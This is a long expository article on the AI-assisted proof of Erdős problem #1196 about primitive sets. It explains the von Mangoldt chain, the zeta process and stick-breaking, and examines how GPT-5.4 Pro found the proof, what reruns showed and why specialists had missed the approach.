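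The exponent of p at time s is the number of clocks in the row before the first one that has rung. It is k if the first k clocks have not rung and the next one has, which has the probability given above. Multiplying the prime powers gives a random number Z_s with the zeta distribution. As time passes, more clocks ring and no exponent can rise, so each later value of Z_s divides every earlier one. Alexeev and colleagues call Z_s the zeta process.

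Suppose that Z_s is 12 at some moment. Then the first two clocks for 2 and the first clock for 3 are still silent, and the next event is whichever of these three rings first:

- If the clock for 3 rings, the process drops to 4. This clock has rate log 3.
- If the second clock for 2 rings, one factor of 2 goes and the process drops to 6. This clock has rate log 2.
- If the first clock for 2 rings, both factors of 2 go at once and the process drops to 3. This clock also has rate log 2.

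The three rates add up to log 12, so dividing each by log 12 gives the von Mangoldt chain's probabilities for the three moves. In general, a prime p that appears k times in n has k silent clocks at the start of its row, each with rate log p, so the total rate over all primes is log n. The process waits at n for a random time with mean 1/log n, then takes one von Mangoldt step.

The hitting probability now follows in one line. If the process ever visits n > 1, it leaves n exactly once. It leaves between the times s and s + ds with probability 1/(ζ(s) n^s) × log n ds, and adding this up over all s > 1 gives

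the integral of log n/(ζ(s) n^s) from s = 1 to infinity = ν(n).

This reproves the exact inequality without checking that ν is invariant, and it uses no starting masses or upper limit X. The reciprocals of the primes add up to infinity, so Z_s grows without bound as s decreases to 1, and the process therefore has no first number. Forwards in time, each run descends from infinity to 1.

The clocks came from GPT-5.4 Pro, which used them in two of ten later runs on the same problem. Tao worked out that they reproduce the von Mangoldt chain in continuous time. Giving a discrete chain random waiting times in this way is a standard technique called Poissonization. With the help of an AI search, he traced it to a 1968 paper by Krishna Athreya and Samuel Karlin.

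### Breaking a stick

Why should this process tell us anything about typical integers? Choose an integer at random near a large number N and let the chain take one step. A prime power q divides about one in q of the integers near N, and the chain removes it from such an integer with probability about Λ(q)/log N. The probability that the removed factor is at most N^t is therefore about

the sum of Λ(q)/(q log N) over all q up to N^t,

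which is close to t, by Mertens' theorem. In other words, each step removes a nearly uniform random fraction of log n.

For a given q, the quotient n/q can be any integer near N/q, and all are about equally likely. So n/q is also a typical integer of its size, and the next step behaves the same way. The process amounts to breaking a stick of length 1 at a uniformly random point, setting one piece aside, breaking the remainder at a uniformly random point, and so on. The length of each piece is the logarithm of a prime factor divided by log n. A number with 100 digits loses about 50 digits on average at the first step and about 25 at the second.

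The joint distribution of the pieces, sorted from largest to smallest, is the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution. Patrick Billingsley proved in 1972 that the prime factors of a random integer follow this distribution in the limit. Arratia, Kochman and Miller gave a new proof in *Extensions of Billingsley's Theorem via Multi-Intensities* (2014) and extended the theorem to other systems in which elements factorise.

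Other classical laws follow from the stick. Let ρ(u) be the limiting probability that a large number n has no prime factor above n^(1/u). For this to happen, the first piece v must be at most 1/u, and the remaining stick, of length 1 − v, must also break into pieces no longer than 1/u. The second event has probability ρ(u(1 − v)). Averaging over v and writing t for uv gives

ρ(u) = (1/u) × the integral of ρ(u − t) from t = 0 to 1,

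with ρ(u) = 1 for u up to 1. This is the equation for the Dickman function. Its value at 2 is 1 − log 2, so about 31% of large numbers have no prime factor above their square root.

The Hardy–Ramanujan theorem comes from counting steps. After a step, the remaining fraction of log n is uniform between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of such a fraction averages −1. So log log n falls by about 1 per step, and it takes about log log n steps to reach small numbers. Almost every step removes a single prime, so n typically has about that many prime factors. The decreases in log log n are nearly independent and exponential, which makes the number of steps approximately Poisson. This explains heuristically why the sizes of the layers N_k follow the Poisson distribution.

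Tao's version of this argument uses the clocks. At time s the process drops at a rate of log Z_s, which averages about 1/(s − 1). The expected number of remaining drops is therefore about log(1/(s − 1)), or roughly log log Z_s. Tao also sketched how to control the variance, which is necessary because the theorem concerns typical numbers, not just the average. He expected the Erdős–Kac theorem, which gives the bell-shaped distribution of the count around log log n, to follow similarly, but he did not work out the details.

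His sketch for the Poisson–Dirichlet law compares the process at times 1 + σ and 1 + Tσ, where T is large and σ is small enough that both times are very close to 1. Between them there are about log T drops, each of which breaks off a nearly uniformly distributed fraction. The logarithm of the later number is only about 1/T of the logarithm of the earlier one, so almost the whole stick has been broken up and the unknown remainder has little effect.

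These derivations are weaker than the original theorems because they apply to a number drawn from the zeta distribution as s tends to 1, while Billingsley chose uniformly from the integers up to x. A standard theorem of Hardy and Littlewood extends such results to logarithmic density, which gives each n weight 1/n. Tao suggested obtaining the uniform version by adding precise information about the size of Z_s, but warned that the calculations become somewhat involved.

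### How much was there before

The closest precursor is a 1993 proof of Billingsley's theorem by Donnelly and Grimmett, in *On the asymptotic distribution of large prime factors*. They list the prime factors of a random integer in a size-biased random order, choosing each next factor with probability proportional to its logarithm. In the limit, the reordered list has the same distribution as the successive pieces of the stick. This ordering defines a process that removes one prime at a time, and the process differs from the von Mangoldt rule only when a prime is repeated. So the random removal of factors and its link with stick-breaking were already in the literature, although for a different purpose.

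In 2002 Richard Arratia went further and constructed a random integer N up to x together with a Poisson–Dirichlet sequence V_1, V_2, ..., so that the two nearly match. If P_1, P_2, ... are the primes of N in decreasing order, the differences between log P_i and V_i log x add up to O(log log x) on average. He conjectured that a better construction would reduce this to O(1). The abstract of the talk *A coupling for prime factors of a random integer* announces a proof of this conjecture, joint with Dimitris Koukoulopoulos.

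The zeta distribution was familiar in this field too. *Tilting Billingsley's model toward a giant prime* (September 2026) credits Lloyd with the limiting law of each ranked prime factor under that distribution and cites Hirth for the connection with stick-breaking. The form of Billingsley's theorem that Tao derived from the zeta process was therefore at least largely known.

A more distant precursor is the Ramaré identity, which for a function f on the whole numbers has the form

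the sum of f(n) over all n = f(1) + the sum of f(np)/ω(np) over all n and all primes p,

where ω counts different prime factors. Each number above 1 shares its value equally among its different primes. For example, f(12) goes half to the pair n = 6, p = 2 and half to the pair n = 4, p = 3. The shares are the transition probabilities of the process that removes a random prime. Lubell's argument uses the same process, but only on the divisors of a single number.

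Tao's wording is therefore more accurate than the press version. In his account, the earlier work on prime factors lacked a way to join the zeta distributions for different s into one random divisibility chain. Arratia and others had studied these distributions one value of s at a time, which is enough for questions about the factors of a single random number. But a primitive set can contain numbers of every size, so bounding it requires a chain that passes through all sizes and hits each n with a known probability.

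Tao calls the emerging subject the "developmental anatomy of integers". The traditional subject treats a large integer as a static object whose organs are its prime factors, while the new one studies an integer that gains or loses prime factors over time. A primitive set is then a set of values of which the changing integer takes at most one. So far this is more a programme than a theory. Apart from the work on Erdős's problems, the zeta process has mostly been used to rederive known laws, and some of those derivations are only sketched. No later paper building on the coupled process seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

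### Polynomials and permutations

Sawin observed that analogues of the results hold for polynomials over a finite field, and Ofir Gorodetsky observed the same for permutations. In both settings the stick-breaking is exact at every finite size, which makes the mechanism easier to see.

Among polynomials with leading coefficient 1 over a finite field with r elements, the irreducible ones play the part of primes, and the degree plays the part of the logarithm. There are r^d such polynomials of degree d, so the Erdős weight of each is 1/(r^d d). *On the size of primitive sets in function fields* (2019) conjectures that, with this weight, the irreducible polynomials have the largest sum of all primitive sets, as the primes do among the integers. A sequel, *On the Erdős primitive set conjecture in function fields* (2020), uses a version of Mertens' product theorem to bound the sum for every primitive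 set, as in the 1935 argument.

The von Mangoldt chain carries over directly to polynomials. Let Λ(g) be the degree of P if g is a power of an irreducible polynomial P, and 0 otherwise. The sum of Λ(g) over the divisors g of f is deg f, so the chain can divide f by g with probability Λ(g)/deg f. The sum of Λ(g) over all g of degree m is exactly r^m, which is the counterpart of the estimates for primes.

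From a random polynomial of degree d, the chain therefore removes a factor of degree m with probability exactly 1/d, for every m from 1 to d. If all multiples of a polynomial f of degree d carry their Erdős weights, the mass that arrives at f in one step is

r^(−d) × (1/(d+1)² + 1/(d+2)² + ...),

which is less than the weight of f because the sum in brackets is less than 1/d. So sub-invariance needs no facts about the zeta function. Adding up the steps that cross from degree D or more to a degree below D then gives a bound for every primitive set whose members all have degree at least D:

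the sum of the weights ≤ D × (1/D² + 1/(D+1)² + ...).

This is about 1.052 for D = 10 and about 1.005 for D = 100, regardless of the field. It exceeds 1 by about 1/(2D), so it tends to 1 as D grows, and it is the counterpart of #1196. Tao suggested that polynomials might also be a good place to try other removal rules before returning to the integers.

Cycles play the role in permutations that prime factors play in integers. One permutation lies below another if we can obtain it by deleting cycles and relabelling the remaining objects. Each step of a natural downward chain deletes the cycle containing a randomly chosen object. In a random permutation of n objects, that cycle is equally likely to have any length from 1 to n, and what remains is again a random permutation. The average number of cycles is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, or about log n. Since the number of objects corresponds to the logarithm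 of an integer, this matches Hardy and Ramanujan's result that a typical integer m has about log log m prime factors.

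## How GPT-5.4 Pro arrived at the proof

GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof with the von Mangoldt chain in a single ChatGPT conversation on 13 April 2026. The answer and a summary of the model's reasoning are public, but the full reasoning is not, and the summary doesn't show where the idea of using Λ came from. Ten later runs of the model on the same problem give a better idea of how much of the result was chance.

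### The prompt and the run

In late 2025, Price and Barreto had started giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from Bloom's catalogue. An AI researcher then gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription, according to Scientific American. Price was trying problems in the same way when he entered #1196 that Monday.

A reader copied his prompt into pr337h4m's thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem* on the discussion site Hacker News. The prompt begins with an instruction not to search the internet. It then presents the task as a test of how well the model can craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs" for a problem about number theory and primitive sets, and calls for a full, unconditional proof or disproof, meaning one that doesn't depend on an unproved hypothesis. After the problem, it adds a reminder that the argument may need creative and novel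 elements.

The copy has a placeholder in place of the problem, so it alone can't rule out that Price also pasted in something else, such as useful lemmas. But according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), he gave the model the problem statement "without other information", and Alexeev and colleagues describe the run as autonomous. Their paper does mention lemmas that people suggested, but those were for the new proof of #164, where GPT-5.4 Pro had human help with the downward chain and with two inequalities that establish sub-invariance. Anyone who says Price's prompt included lemmas has probably confused the two proofs.

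The prompt therefore named the field and hinted that the problem was hard, but it didn't suggest a method or indicate whether the conjecture was true. Some readers of the thread thought the ban on searching mattered, because the model might otherwise have learned that the problem was open and given up. Others wondered whether the request for creativity had helped. Nobody seems to have compared runs with and without these instructions. The ban also didn't prevent the model from using what it had learned in training, and Lubell's argument, the von Mangoldt identity and Lichtman's papers were all in print by then.

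The model reasoned for 80 minutes and 17 seconds before it answered. Writing the solution up as a LaTeX paper took about another 30 minutes, according to The Decoder. Price contrasted this with Erdős problem #851, which had taken more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning.

### From the raw text to the published proof

Price thought the solution looked right and sent it to Barreto, who realised it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor", and that an expert had to sift through it to work out what it meant. According to a comment on Bloom's page for the problem, AI-generated proofs, including this one, tend to dwell on routine steps without stressing the most original parts of the argument.

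A poorly written proof is hard to check by reading, but a computer check doesn't depend on the writing. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that Price and Barreto usually feed a proposed solution back into ChatGPT to look for errors and try again, until it finds none. For #1196, Barreto also had software from Math Inc. translate the proof into Lean and certify it. This was unusual in the spring of 2026 because much of mathematics was still missing from Lean's libraries, but the proof of #1196 needs little beyond Mertens' theorem, the von Mangoldt identity and some estimates.

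Lichtman and Tao then shortened the argument. According to the blog post *A formula from another field opened Erdős problem*, an eight-page note organising the argument circulated before the eight-author paper. The paper followed on 4 May, three weeks after the run, as a work in progress.

The central idea in both the raw and published versions is a random chain of divisors with probabilities that come from Λ. Much of the surrounding theory came later. Tao told Castelvecchi that the model's solution had established the link between numbers and probability only implicitly. The exactly invariant weight ν and the upward chain it makes possible came out of the forum discussion after the proof appeared.

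Alexeev and colleagues state that they generated and reviewed the final proofs themselves, using the AI's versions as starting points where appropriate. They also used ChatGPT to find literature, proofread the paper and suggest further results. Its suggestions led to five remarks in the paper, including the cut-capacity inequality, and they discarded several other suggestions.

In his blog post on the paper, Tao divides work on a problem into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. AI tools made the first two steps extremely fast for #1196. Digesting the proof, which means turning it into a coherent account that connects it with past and future work, was slower and still needed experts.

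### The published reasoning summary

ChatGPT shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. The summary for this run is 55 pages long, according to a commenter on Bloom's page. Price made it public by linking to the chat, and another comment outlines how it proceeds.

Early on, the model tried the random-chain approach behind Sperner's theorem and the LYM inequality, which is essentially the method of the final proof. About halfway through, it seems to have abandoned this approach for very different ones. At one point it was looking for counterexamples, which was sensible because the prompt had asked for a proof or a disproof. Later it returned to random chains, but with weights closer to those of the largest-prime chain than to ν.

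Λ is prominent in the answer but does not appear in the summary, so the model must have reached it in a step that the summary leaves out. The commenter called the process chaotic and full of dead ends, and added that a human mathematician's early thoughts on a problem would probably look similar.

A later commenter asks where the von Mangoldt process first came up and why the model kept it after dropping so many other ideas. A list of ideas doesn't explain a discovery unless we also know how the model filtered out the bad ones, and the summary shows hardly any of that filtering.

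One forum user, a computer scientist, tried to recover the missing steps by continuing the original conversation and asking GPT-5.4 Pro to audit its own solution. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a related model, wrote the questions and summarised the answers. According to that summary, the successful approach survived "because its defects were more repairable". Each apparent problem came down to a local check, which the approach passed, while other approaches kept running into the same obstacle. The main example of a failed approach was a method based on the least prime factor.

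This is weak evidence about what happened on 13 April. A model answering questions about an earlier run writes new text with the finished proof in front of it, so it could easily produce a plausible story about repairable defects whether or not the story was true. One commenter who favoured such questioning noted that it works best when the model still has access to its hidden reasoning, but nobody has shown that GPT-5.4 Pro did here. The questions also came from a model that had read the forum's theories about the run. Without the full reasoning, there is nothing to check the answers against. Even if the answers are accurate, the audit did not establish when Λ came in. The commenter who had asked for the missing information found the audit "somewhat helpful, but still inconclusive" on the most important points.

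### Ten more runs

The same commenter suggested there might be no coherent strategy to find. People were running thousands of instances of these models on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the successes. If enough instances try enough ideas, one of them may succeed by chance, and its reasoning will then look more purposeful than it was. The commenter proposed running the model on #1196 several more times without internet access, ideally after announcing the plan and committing to report failures too.

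Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten times, with a request not to search the internet, and shared the results with Tao. Eight runs produced a proof. The other two only rated the conjecture as plausible. Gavin Leech of Arb Research supplied the running times, and another forum user posted them on Bloom's page with the length of each answer:

| Run | Time | Length of answer in bytes | Proof |
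|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 min 11 s | 6,826 | no |
| 2 | 58 min 55 s | 5,477 | yes |
| 3 | 57 min 4 s | 4,318 | yes |
| 4 | 52 min 10 s | 4,502 | yes |
| 5 | 53 min 23 s | 4,060 | yes |
| 6 | 47 min 23 s | 4,920 | yes |
| 7 | 67 min 27 s | 4,933 | yes |
| 8 | 2 min 11 s | 8,780 | no |
| 9 | 37 min 36 s | 5,919 | yes |
| 10 | 62 min 37 s | 5,279 | yes |

All eight successful runs were faster than the original. Run 8 stopped after two minutes, and Leech suspected a bug. The two answers without a proof are the longest.

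Almost all the runs used a random chain with good hitting probabilities, and many called this the Lubell method. Several reached the exact inequality, in which the weights ν(a) of a primitive set add up to at most 1. Runs 4 and 7 built their chains from the exponential clocks that later became the zeta process. None of the ten runs highlighted the von Mangoldt chain.

The model probably didn't copy the solution that was public by then. The solution on the forum was built around the von Mangoldt chain, and a run that had found it would probably have used that chain too. Copying is still possible, because the ban on searching was only an instruction. The proof is also unlikely to have been in the training data, because GPT-5.4 Pro was in use before the proof existed.

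The reruns largely rule out luck as the explanation for the model's success on this particular problem. If its success rate were 44%, eight or more proofs in ten runs would happen only about one time in 40, so the true rate is probably higher. Price did not need thousands of attempts to get a proof of #1196. Readers of pr337h4m's thread also tried his prompt. One reported that the newer GPT-5.5 Pro took 17 minutes to give a proof with the error term O(1/log x), while another made no progress on the free plan. These reports are much less informative than Arb's runs because readers chose what to post.

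Arb tested #1196 because the model had already solved it, so the success rate of 8 in 10 doesn't show how well the model does on other open problems. Measuring that without selective reporting requires a list of problems fixed beforehand, with results for all of them. The benchmark paper *FrontierMath Erdős* describes such a test. A model can try each problem only once, using up to $300 and 72 hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* results page. By the autumn of 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems since the benchmark began.

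### Was the model lucky to choose Λ?

The argument about luck began with the one-prime process, which moves from n to n/p with probability v_p(n) log p/log n, where v_p(n) is the number of times p divides n. This process differs from the von Mangoldt chain only when n has a repeated prime factor, so one might expect it to work equally well.

Barreto found an explicit invariant weight for it. For n > 1, the weight is

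a(n) × the integral of log n × e^(−P(s)) / n^s from s = 1 to infinity,

where P(s) is the sum of 1/p^s over all primes p, and a(n) is the product of 1/v_p(n)! over the primes that divide n. Apart from the factor a(n), this is the formula for ν with 1/ζ(s) replaced by e^(−P(s)).

The factorials are there to cancel the repeated primes in the transition probabilities. A step from np to n has v_p(np) in its probability, and v_p(np) × a(np) = a(n). Once this factor has gone, the total mass that arrives at n is a(n) times the integral of

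e^(−P(s)) × (the sum of log p/p^s over all p) / n^s.

The product of the first two factors is the derivative of e^(−P(s)), so integration by parts gives back the weight of n, as it did for ν.

But a(n) makes the weight useless for a direct proof of #1196, because such a proof needs every large n to receive nearly its full Erdős weight, and here that is true only on average. For large n, the weight is close to 1.371 × a(n)/(n log n). If no prime divides n twice, n receives about 1.37 times its Erdős weight. If 2 is the only prime that divides n more than once, n receives about 0.69 times its Erdős weight when the highest power of 2 dividing it is 4, and about 0.23 times when it is 8.

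Restricting the von Mangoldt chain to squarefree numbers causes a similar problem. The natural formula then contains the product of 1/(1 − 1/p) over the primes that divide n, so a large multiple of 6 receives at least about three times its Erdős weight.

Tao concluded on Bloom's page that the AI had in some sense been "lucky" to find the one approach that worked. He wanted to see the model's full reasoning to learn whether it had tried many nearby approaches by brute force. He had met the same difficulty in his own work on the Collatz problem, which asks what happens when one repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces odd n by 3n + 1. The nearly invariant weight he constructed there has an awkward factor that depends on divisibility by powers of 3, which was the main reason his paper was so complicated. It seemed to him "a minor miracle" that ν depends only on the size of n.

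Sawin replied that the von Mangoldt chain's success was "not exactly luck", because its transition probabilities are compatible with a weight that depends only on a number's size. In the one-prime process, the mass arriving at n from np has an extra factor of v_p(n) + 1, which depends on how n factorises. So someone who wants a weight that depends only on size has a reason to prefer Λ.

Sawin also disputed that the factorials show a defect in the one-prime process, because they belong to Barreto's weight, which is only one of many. He said one could instead start with the Erdős weight, apply the process repeatedly, and take the limit, which should be close to 1/(n log n). Tao agreed and explained that, for a typical large n, the prime that the process removes is large and occurs only once, so the two processes are nearly identical.

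In fact, the one-prime process proves #1196 as well, if one uses the flow network version of the argument, which needs no invariant weight. Let the arrow from np to n carry

(v_p(n) + 1) log p / (np log²(np)).

The outflow of n is still exactly 1/(n log n). The inflow is the same as before, up to an error of O(1/(n log² n)), plus an extra amount of at most g(n)/(n log² n), where g(n) is the sum of v_p(n) log p/p over the primes that divide n. For a power of 2, g(n) is half of log n, so the extra inflow can be nearly half the Erdős weight. But such numbers are rare, and the average of g(n) over all integers is about 0.755. The total extra inflow over all n ≥ x is therefore O(1/log x). The extra flow from above x to below x is at most 1/log² x times the sum of g(n)/n over n < x, which is also O(1/log x). The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

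Alexeev and colleagues have also published a proof that uses a one-prime process with adjusted probabilities. They use it to prove a theorem about odd numbers, from which they deduce the original form of #1196. The von Mangoldt chain is the tidiest approach, but it was not the only one that could have worked.

A separate argument against luck is that the step to Λ is short. One commenter on Bloom's page had tried to reverse-engineer the proof with GPT-5.4 Thinking. They started from a general rule that removes q from n with probability w(q)/C(n), where C(n) is the sum of w(q) over the divisors of n. For the Erdős weight to be sub-invariant, one needs

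log m × the sum of w(q)/(q log(mq) C(mq)) over all q ≤ 1.

According to the commenter, the model strongly favoured C(n) = log n because otherwise the sum "has no reason to simplify". With that choice, w has to be Λ. The commenter admitted that this reasoning was rather ad hoc. They also already knew the answer, so GPT-5.4 Pro could have made the step this way, but we can't tell whether it did.

Another commenter doubted that a model could find a new approach by chance, because there are so many possible approaches. The reruns suggest this is right about the general method, since nearly all of them began with Lubell's idea. Luck may have played a larger part in the particular form of the first proof, since the von Mangoldt chain was prominent in only one of eleven runs. However, the runs that reached the exact inequality had found the chain's invariant weight, and the clocks in runs 4 and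 7 produce the same chain in continuous time. Sawin suspected some luck, given how AI had done on similar problems, but he wrote that before Tao reported Arb's results.

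## Why specialists had stayed with the standard approach

GPT-5.4 Pro proved #1196 again in eight of ten later runs, using ideas that had all been in print by 1966. Yet specialists who knew those ideas had worked on the problem for years without success. Lichtman and Tao have both tried to explain this, and their first explanations seem to contradict each other. Their explanations combine mathematical claims, which we can check, with guesses about what mathematicians find natural.

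### Earlier attempts

Lichtman began working on #164, the conjecture about the primes, in 2018, his last undergraduate year at Dartmouth College. Pomerance, his adviser there, more or less "came out of retirement to work with him", another former student said in Quanta Magazine's *Graduate Student's Side Project Proves Prime Number Conjecture* (2022). Lichtman then moved to Oxford for a doctorate under James Maynard. He worked mostly on other questions about primes and kept #164 for evenings, weekends and holidays. In Leiden Science Magazine's *A modest person, yet bold mathematician*, he recalls trying to prove it "in all sorts of ways", most of which failed. He felt guilty about spending time on a hobby instead of his dissertation.

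Lichtman had also been thinking about #1196, and he continued for years after settling #164, for a total of seven years according to the BBC's More or Less episode *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026). After the AI proof appeared, he wrote that he had often discussed the problem with Maynard and had also consulted Pomerance, Andrew Granville, Kannan Soundararajan and Jacob Fox, among others. Fox works in combinatorics, the field that Lubell's argument comes from. A lack of contact between number theorists and people who knew such methods is therefore not a sufficient explanation, although Lichtman hasn't said what he asked Fox.

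In his comment on Bloom's page, he mentions his requests to Noam Brown at OpenAI and Freddie Manners at DeepMind, which brought mixed results, alongside the integrals from his plan for the k largest primes. If he asked about those integrals, the AI systems received the problem only after someone had made the standard first move. Price, by contrast, gave GPT-5.4 Pro the original statement. The earlier mixed results are therefore weak evidence of whether an older model could have proved #1196 directly.

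The published record shows less work on #1196 than headlines about a 60-year-old problem suggest. Sárközy repeated the problem in a 1997 survey, and Tao called it one of the best-known open problems about primitive sets when he announced the paper by Alexeev and colleagues. But Lichtman wrote in 2022 that not much had been proved in this direction until very recently, and most of the documented work comes from him and the people he consulted. With so few people involved, it is less surprising that they shared a starting point.

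### Two accounts of the first move

Lichtman wrote on the social-media site X that all work on the subject since 1935 had implicitly accepted the step from analysis to probability. In his view, this step was so natural that researchers overlooked the possibility of staying with analysis by using Λ. He compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

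Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". In a forum comment that Heise's *Creative solution* quotes, he described this turn as transferring the problem "to a continuous setting". The AI runs instead "stayed in the discrete world" and used tools such as the LYM inequality.

Taken literally, the two accounts conflict. In Lichtman's version, the specialists left analysis, the mathematics of limits and continuous quantities, too early, while in Tao's they moved to it too early. The press coverage is no clearer. Heise presents the link with random processes as the surprising part of the AI's proof. Castelvecchi, citing commenters on various platforms, reports that people had used the language of probability and GPT had not. Physics World wrongly attributes the probabilistic framing to Erdős's original problem,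 which asks about a sum and doesn't mention probability.

Lichtman and Tao can both be right if they are describing the same step. The 1935 argument replaces each weight 1/(a log a) with the density of L_a, the set of multiples of a that add no prime factor smaller than P(a), the largest prime factor of a. It uses primitivity only after this step. The density is the chance that a random large integer belongs to L_a, so the step can be called a move to probability. The density is also a limit, and by Mertens' product theorem it can be replaced, up to a constant, with the smooth expression 1/(a log P(a)), so the step is also a move to a continuous setting. The new proof keeps the weight 1/(a log a) and works with an exact identity about divisors.

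The model still used probability in a wider sense. The published summary of its reasoning starts with random chains, and nearly all the later runs started with them too.

The mathematics supports the part of this explanation that Lichtman and Tao share, because the factor e^γ enters through the exchange. It doesn't show whether specialists found the exchange tempting. Lichtman can reliably describe his own experience, but not that of everyone who has worked in the area since 1935.

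His claim about all previous work is also a little too strong, at least for #164. Lichtman's own 2022 paper describes another strategy, which stays entirely within analysis. It starts from

1/(a log a) = the integral of a^(−t) from t = 1 to infinity.

Specialists had also tried an analytic opening, but it didn't work. The Erdős sum is the integral over t above 1 of the sum of a^(−t), so the primes would have the largest Erdős sum if they had the largest sum of a^(−t) among all primitive sets at every such t. They do so only for t above about 1.14, so the comparison fails on the part of the integral near 1. The invariant weight ν of the von Mangoldt chain is an integral over the same powers, now multiplied by log a/ζ(t), and the chain bounds the whole integral without comparing sets at each t.

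### Were the old arguments too discrete?

A commenter on Bloom's page questioned Tao's description. They could find only one transfer to a continuous setting in the literature, in the work of Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong, who estimated the Erdős sum of a layer N_k by a k-fold integral. The members of N_k are at least 2^k, so the new theorem shows only that f(N_k) is at most 1 + O(1/k). The integral gives the actual difference from 1, which is of order k² 2^(−k).

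The commenter added that Erdős's 1935 argument divides the integers up to N into separate families, one for each member of the primitive set, and that later arguments build on this. The approach was discrete and, if anything, "too discrete", because it worked with partitions of sets when it should have worked with functions.

The number 30 and the primitive set {6, 10, 15} show the difference. Erdős's method has to place 30 in a single family. It belongs to L_6, because 30 = 6 × 5 and 5 is larger than the primes in 6, so 10 and 15 get nothing from it. The von Mangoldt chain divides 30 among all three:

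| Member | Share of 30 in the 1935 argument | Share of 30 in the von Mangoldt chain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.473 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.323 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.204 |

The weakness behind this objection is real, because any rule that sends each number to just one smaller divisor must miss some divisibility relations. For example, the rule can send 6 to 2 or to 3 but not to both, so a bound based on it also applies to {3, 6} or to {2, 6}, neither of which is primitive. Lichtman proved that, for the rule that removes the largest prime, the bound loses the whole factor e^γ as a result. Nobody seems to have shown that every other rule of this kind must also lose a constant factor.

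Tao's word "continuous" fits the later stages of the standard approach better than its 1935 opening. The 2022 proof ends with an integral, and the plan for k primes led to an integral in k dimensions.

### The largest prime and all the primes

Tao accepted the point and clarified that he had meant "Archimedean" versus "arithmetic" more than continuous versus discrete. A number's Archimedean information is its ordinary size, and its arithmetic information is how often each prime divides it. He wrote that earlier arguments had tracked a number's size and only one arithmetic fact, its largest prime factor. The new methods use all the prime factors.

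Lichtman replied that these were exactly his thoughts in different language. His L-primitive sets, he noted, capture just the information about the largest prime.

This explanation is the best supported, because the bound e^γ can't be improved for those sets. Alexeev and colleagues say that, in retrospect, this helps explain why leaving the largest-prime chain is useful. The 2022 improvement, which came from using the second-largest prime, also fits this explanation.

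The von Mangoldt chain uses all the primes in the sense that it can remove any prime factor, but the calculation never has to list the prime factors of the number it arrives at. Lichtman's plan would also have gone beyond the largest prime, but it would have become more complicated as it did so, because it recorded the k largest primes one by one and needed another variable for each. He described the new proof as cutting a "Gordian knot".

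The older approach may still work. Lichtman thought that his sequence of constructions might capture all the arithmetic information in the limit as k grows, and nobody has ruled that out.

### The pull of partial success

The barrier at e^γ explains why one version of the approach had to stop at 1.781, but not why specialists stayed with the approach. Lichtman himself proved the barrier four years before the AI proof, in the same paper that improved the bound to 1.399.

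Specialists probably stayed with the standard approach partly because it kept producing results. On #164, Lichtman and Pomerance reached a bound of about 1.781. Greg Martin, a number theorist who had worked on related problems, told Quanta Magazine that this was "only about 10% bigger" than the conjectured maximum. Maynard called their argument a variation of Erdős's original ideas. One more refinement, using the second-largest prime, was then just enough to prove #164. Maynard said he did not know whether that was luck.

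For #1196, the same refinement lowered the bound from 1.781 to 1.399, removing about half of the excess over 1. Someone who had just solved the more famous problem this way, and had made this much progress on #1196, had good reason to try a third prime before looking for a different method. Lichtman's remark that he had long had the idea of repeating the construction k times is consistent with this.

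This explanation is an inference from the order of events. Lichtman has not said that earlier gains kept him from looking elsewhere, and he did try other methods on #164. The explanation also covers only the recent years. The limiting bound on #1196 improved only once between 1935 and 2026, so before 2022 there was no run of successes to encourage anyone. For most of that time, the simpler explanation is that few people were working on the problem.

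### Difficulty before and after a proof

Tao told Scientific American that the problem was perhaps easier than expected and that there seemed to have been "some kind of mental block". Other problems, such as the finite-field Kakeya problem and the sensitivity conjecture, have also turned out to be far easier than they looked.

The Kakeya problem over a finite field with q elements asks how small a set of points in n dimensions can be if it contains a line in every direction. Thomas Wolff asked in 1999 whether such a set must contain at least some fixed share of all q^n points, depending only on the dimension. Several strong mathematicians, including Tao, obtained partial results. Zeev Dvir's proof of 2008 needs about a page:

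1. If the set is too small, some nonzero polynomial of degree less than q vanishes at all its points, because the polynomial has more coefficients to choose than conditions to satisfy.
2. On each line in the set, this polynomial has q zeros but degree less than q, so it is zero as a polynomial along the line.
3. The highest-degree part of the polynomial therefore vanishes in every direction. That is impossible for a nonzero polynomial of degree less than q.

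The sensitivity conjecture, from around 1990, compares two measures of how strongly a yes-or-no function reacts to changes in its input. In 1992 Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial reduced it to whether, in any selection of more than half of the n-dimensional cube's corners, some selected corner must have many selected neighbours. Hao Huang showed in 2019 that one always has at least √n. He put plus and minus signs on the edges so that the square of the resulting matrix is n times the identity. Half of the matrix's eigenvalues are then √n, and a textbook theorem implies that the part of the matrix for any selection of more than half of the corners has an eigenvalue of at least √n.

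Both proofs use tools that experts already knew, just as the proof of #1196 uses Λ. But only the Kakeya problem is a close parallel, because Dvir replaced the methods people had been using. On the sensitivity conjecture, specialists had taken the right first step but lacked the final one.

A short proof can be hard to find even if it is easy to check. Lichtman told More or Less that he was sceptical when the solution to #1196 reached him, and that he then needed about an hour with the raw output to see that it was correct. He has also written that the proof is "strikingly compact post-hoc", but that its construction is quite special among many similar variations. Tao later took the view that there are several natural ways to proceed.

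Later evidence supports Tao's view. Besides the successful reruns, the process that removes one prime at a time also gives a proof. The problem was not very hard for GPT-5.4 Pro, but that doesn't make it easy for people, who can't try dozens of ideas in an hour and may rely too much on ideas that have worked before.

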